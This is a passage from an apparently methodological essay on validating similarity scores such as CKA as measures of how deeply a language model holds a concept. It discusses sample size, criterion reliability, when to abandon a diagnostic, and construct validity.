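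These calculations assume that the concepts are independent, which is often false. If the 24 facts fall into four kinds, such as recent events and blatant falsehoods, and the score distinguishes only between kinds, the effective sample size is closer to four. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Khandait and Gerken describe how the ReSi benchmark correlates similarity with differences in accuracy over all 45 pairs of ten trained networks. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the 45 results contain less information than 45 independent ones would.

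An unreliable criterion makes a good score look worse than it is. If repeated measurements of resistance correlate at only 0.6 and repeated measurements of the score correlate at 0.9, a true correlation of 0.7 between resistance and the score would appear as about 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.51. Researchers should therefore measure the reliability of both before concluding that a score has failed.

### When to abandon the diagnostic

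A user should stop using the score to measure a given sense of depth if absent and firmly held concepts get overlapping scores. Failure on held-out concepts is also enough reason to stop if the sample is large enough. For example, if a user decided in advance that the score needs a correlation of at least 0.6 to be worth acting on, an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 would rule out the score, but an interval from 0.12 to 0.75 would mean the study was too small to tell.

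The user can also reasonably drop the score if a probe or a few questions predict the criterion equally well, or if the score stops predicting resistance once the user controls for the concept's frequency or the amount of training. If the relation reverses in a second model family, the score may still work in the first, but the user should repeat the validation before applying it to a new model.

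A similarity score is also suspect if an intervention can change it without changing the criterion. If a developer can raise a fact's score by enlarging its direction in the activations, but the model still abandons the fact as easily as before, the score is unsafe to use wherever training might affect it. It could still be informative about models whose training did not target it.

Fixed thresholds can't replace these tests. Mechanistic Validity's *E04 — Centered Kernel Alignment* suggests that a CKA above 0.9 between a full model and one with parts disabled means the remaining parts preserve nearly all of the representational structure, while a score below 0.5 means significant damage. It notes that CKA doesn't show whether the preserved structure is relevant to the task, but gives no procedure for calibrating the two thresholds. Two unrelated layers can score above 0.9 by chance if there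 are few sentences, and the layer that lost politeness entirely still scored 0.99.

### If nobody agrees on what depth is

A sceptic could object that validation is impossible because researchers have no agreed criterion of depth. If one researcher means resistance to argument and another means generality, a score might pass one's test and fail the other's, and nobody could say who was right.

*A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates two questions that this objection conflates: whether a measure captures a given construct (construct validity) and whether the construct itself is a good one (*construct legitimacy*). The objection casts doubt on the legitimacy of depth as a single construct, but researchers can still test whether a score predicts how many challenges a fact survives, or how much performance drops after an ablation. They can validate the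 score separately for each sense of depth and report, for example, that it predicts resistance but not generality.

This reply works better for some senses than for others. Prominence has an exact definition, so a researcher only needs to check that the score estimates it accurately. Use and resistance have fairly clear tests, although the results depend on which ablations or challenges the researcher chooses. Generality is harder to test because no finite set of tasks covers every situation where a fact could be relevant. A score validated on tasks about smart ovens and bakery budgets might not predict whether the model applies the fact to a chemistry problem.

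*Validity is a Theoretical Problem* argues that validation is circular when researchers use the same correlations to define a construct and to validate a measure of it. It proposes building computational models of how a mental process produces behaviour, then simulating whether a task would detect that process. Researchers can similarly test a depth score on networks trained on chosen features, like those of Lampinen and colleagues. If the score doesn't recover how much the networks' outputs depend on each feature, it fails as a measure of feature use, though people may also mean other things by depth.

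Researchers who want a single measure of depth can test whether one is justified by measuring prominence, use, generality and resistance for the same hundred concepts. Strong correlations among all four, after controlling for how common each concept is, would justify speaking of depth in general. If the correlations are weak, a single score would average unrelated properties, and researchers should report each property separately.
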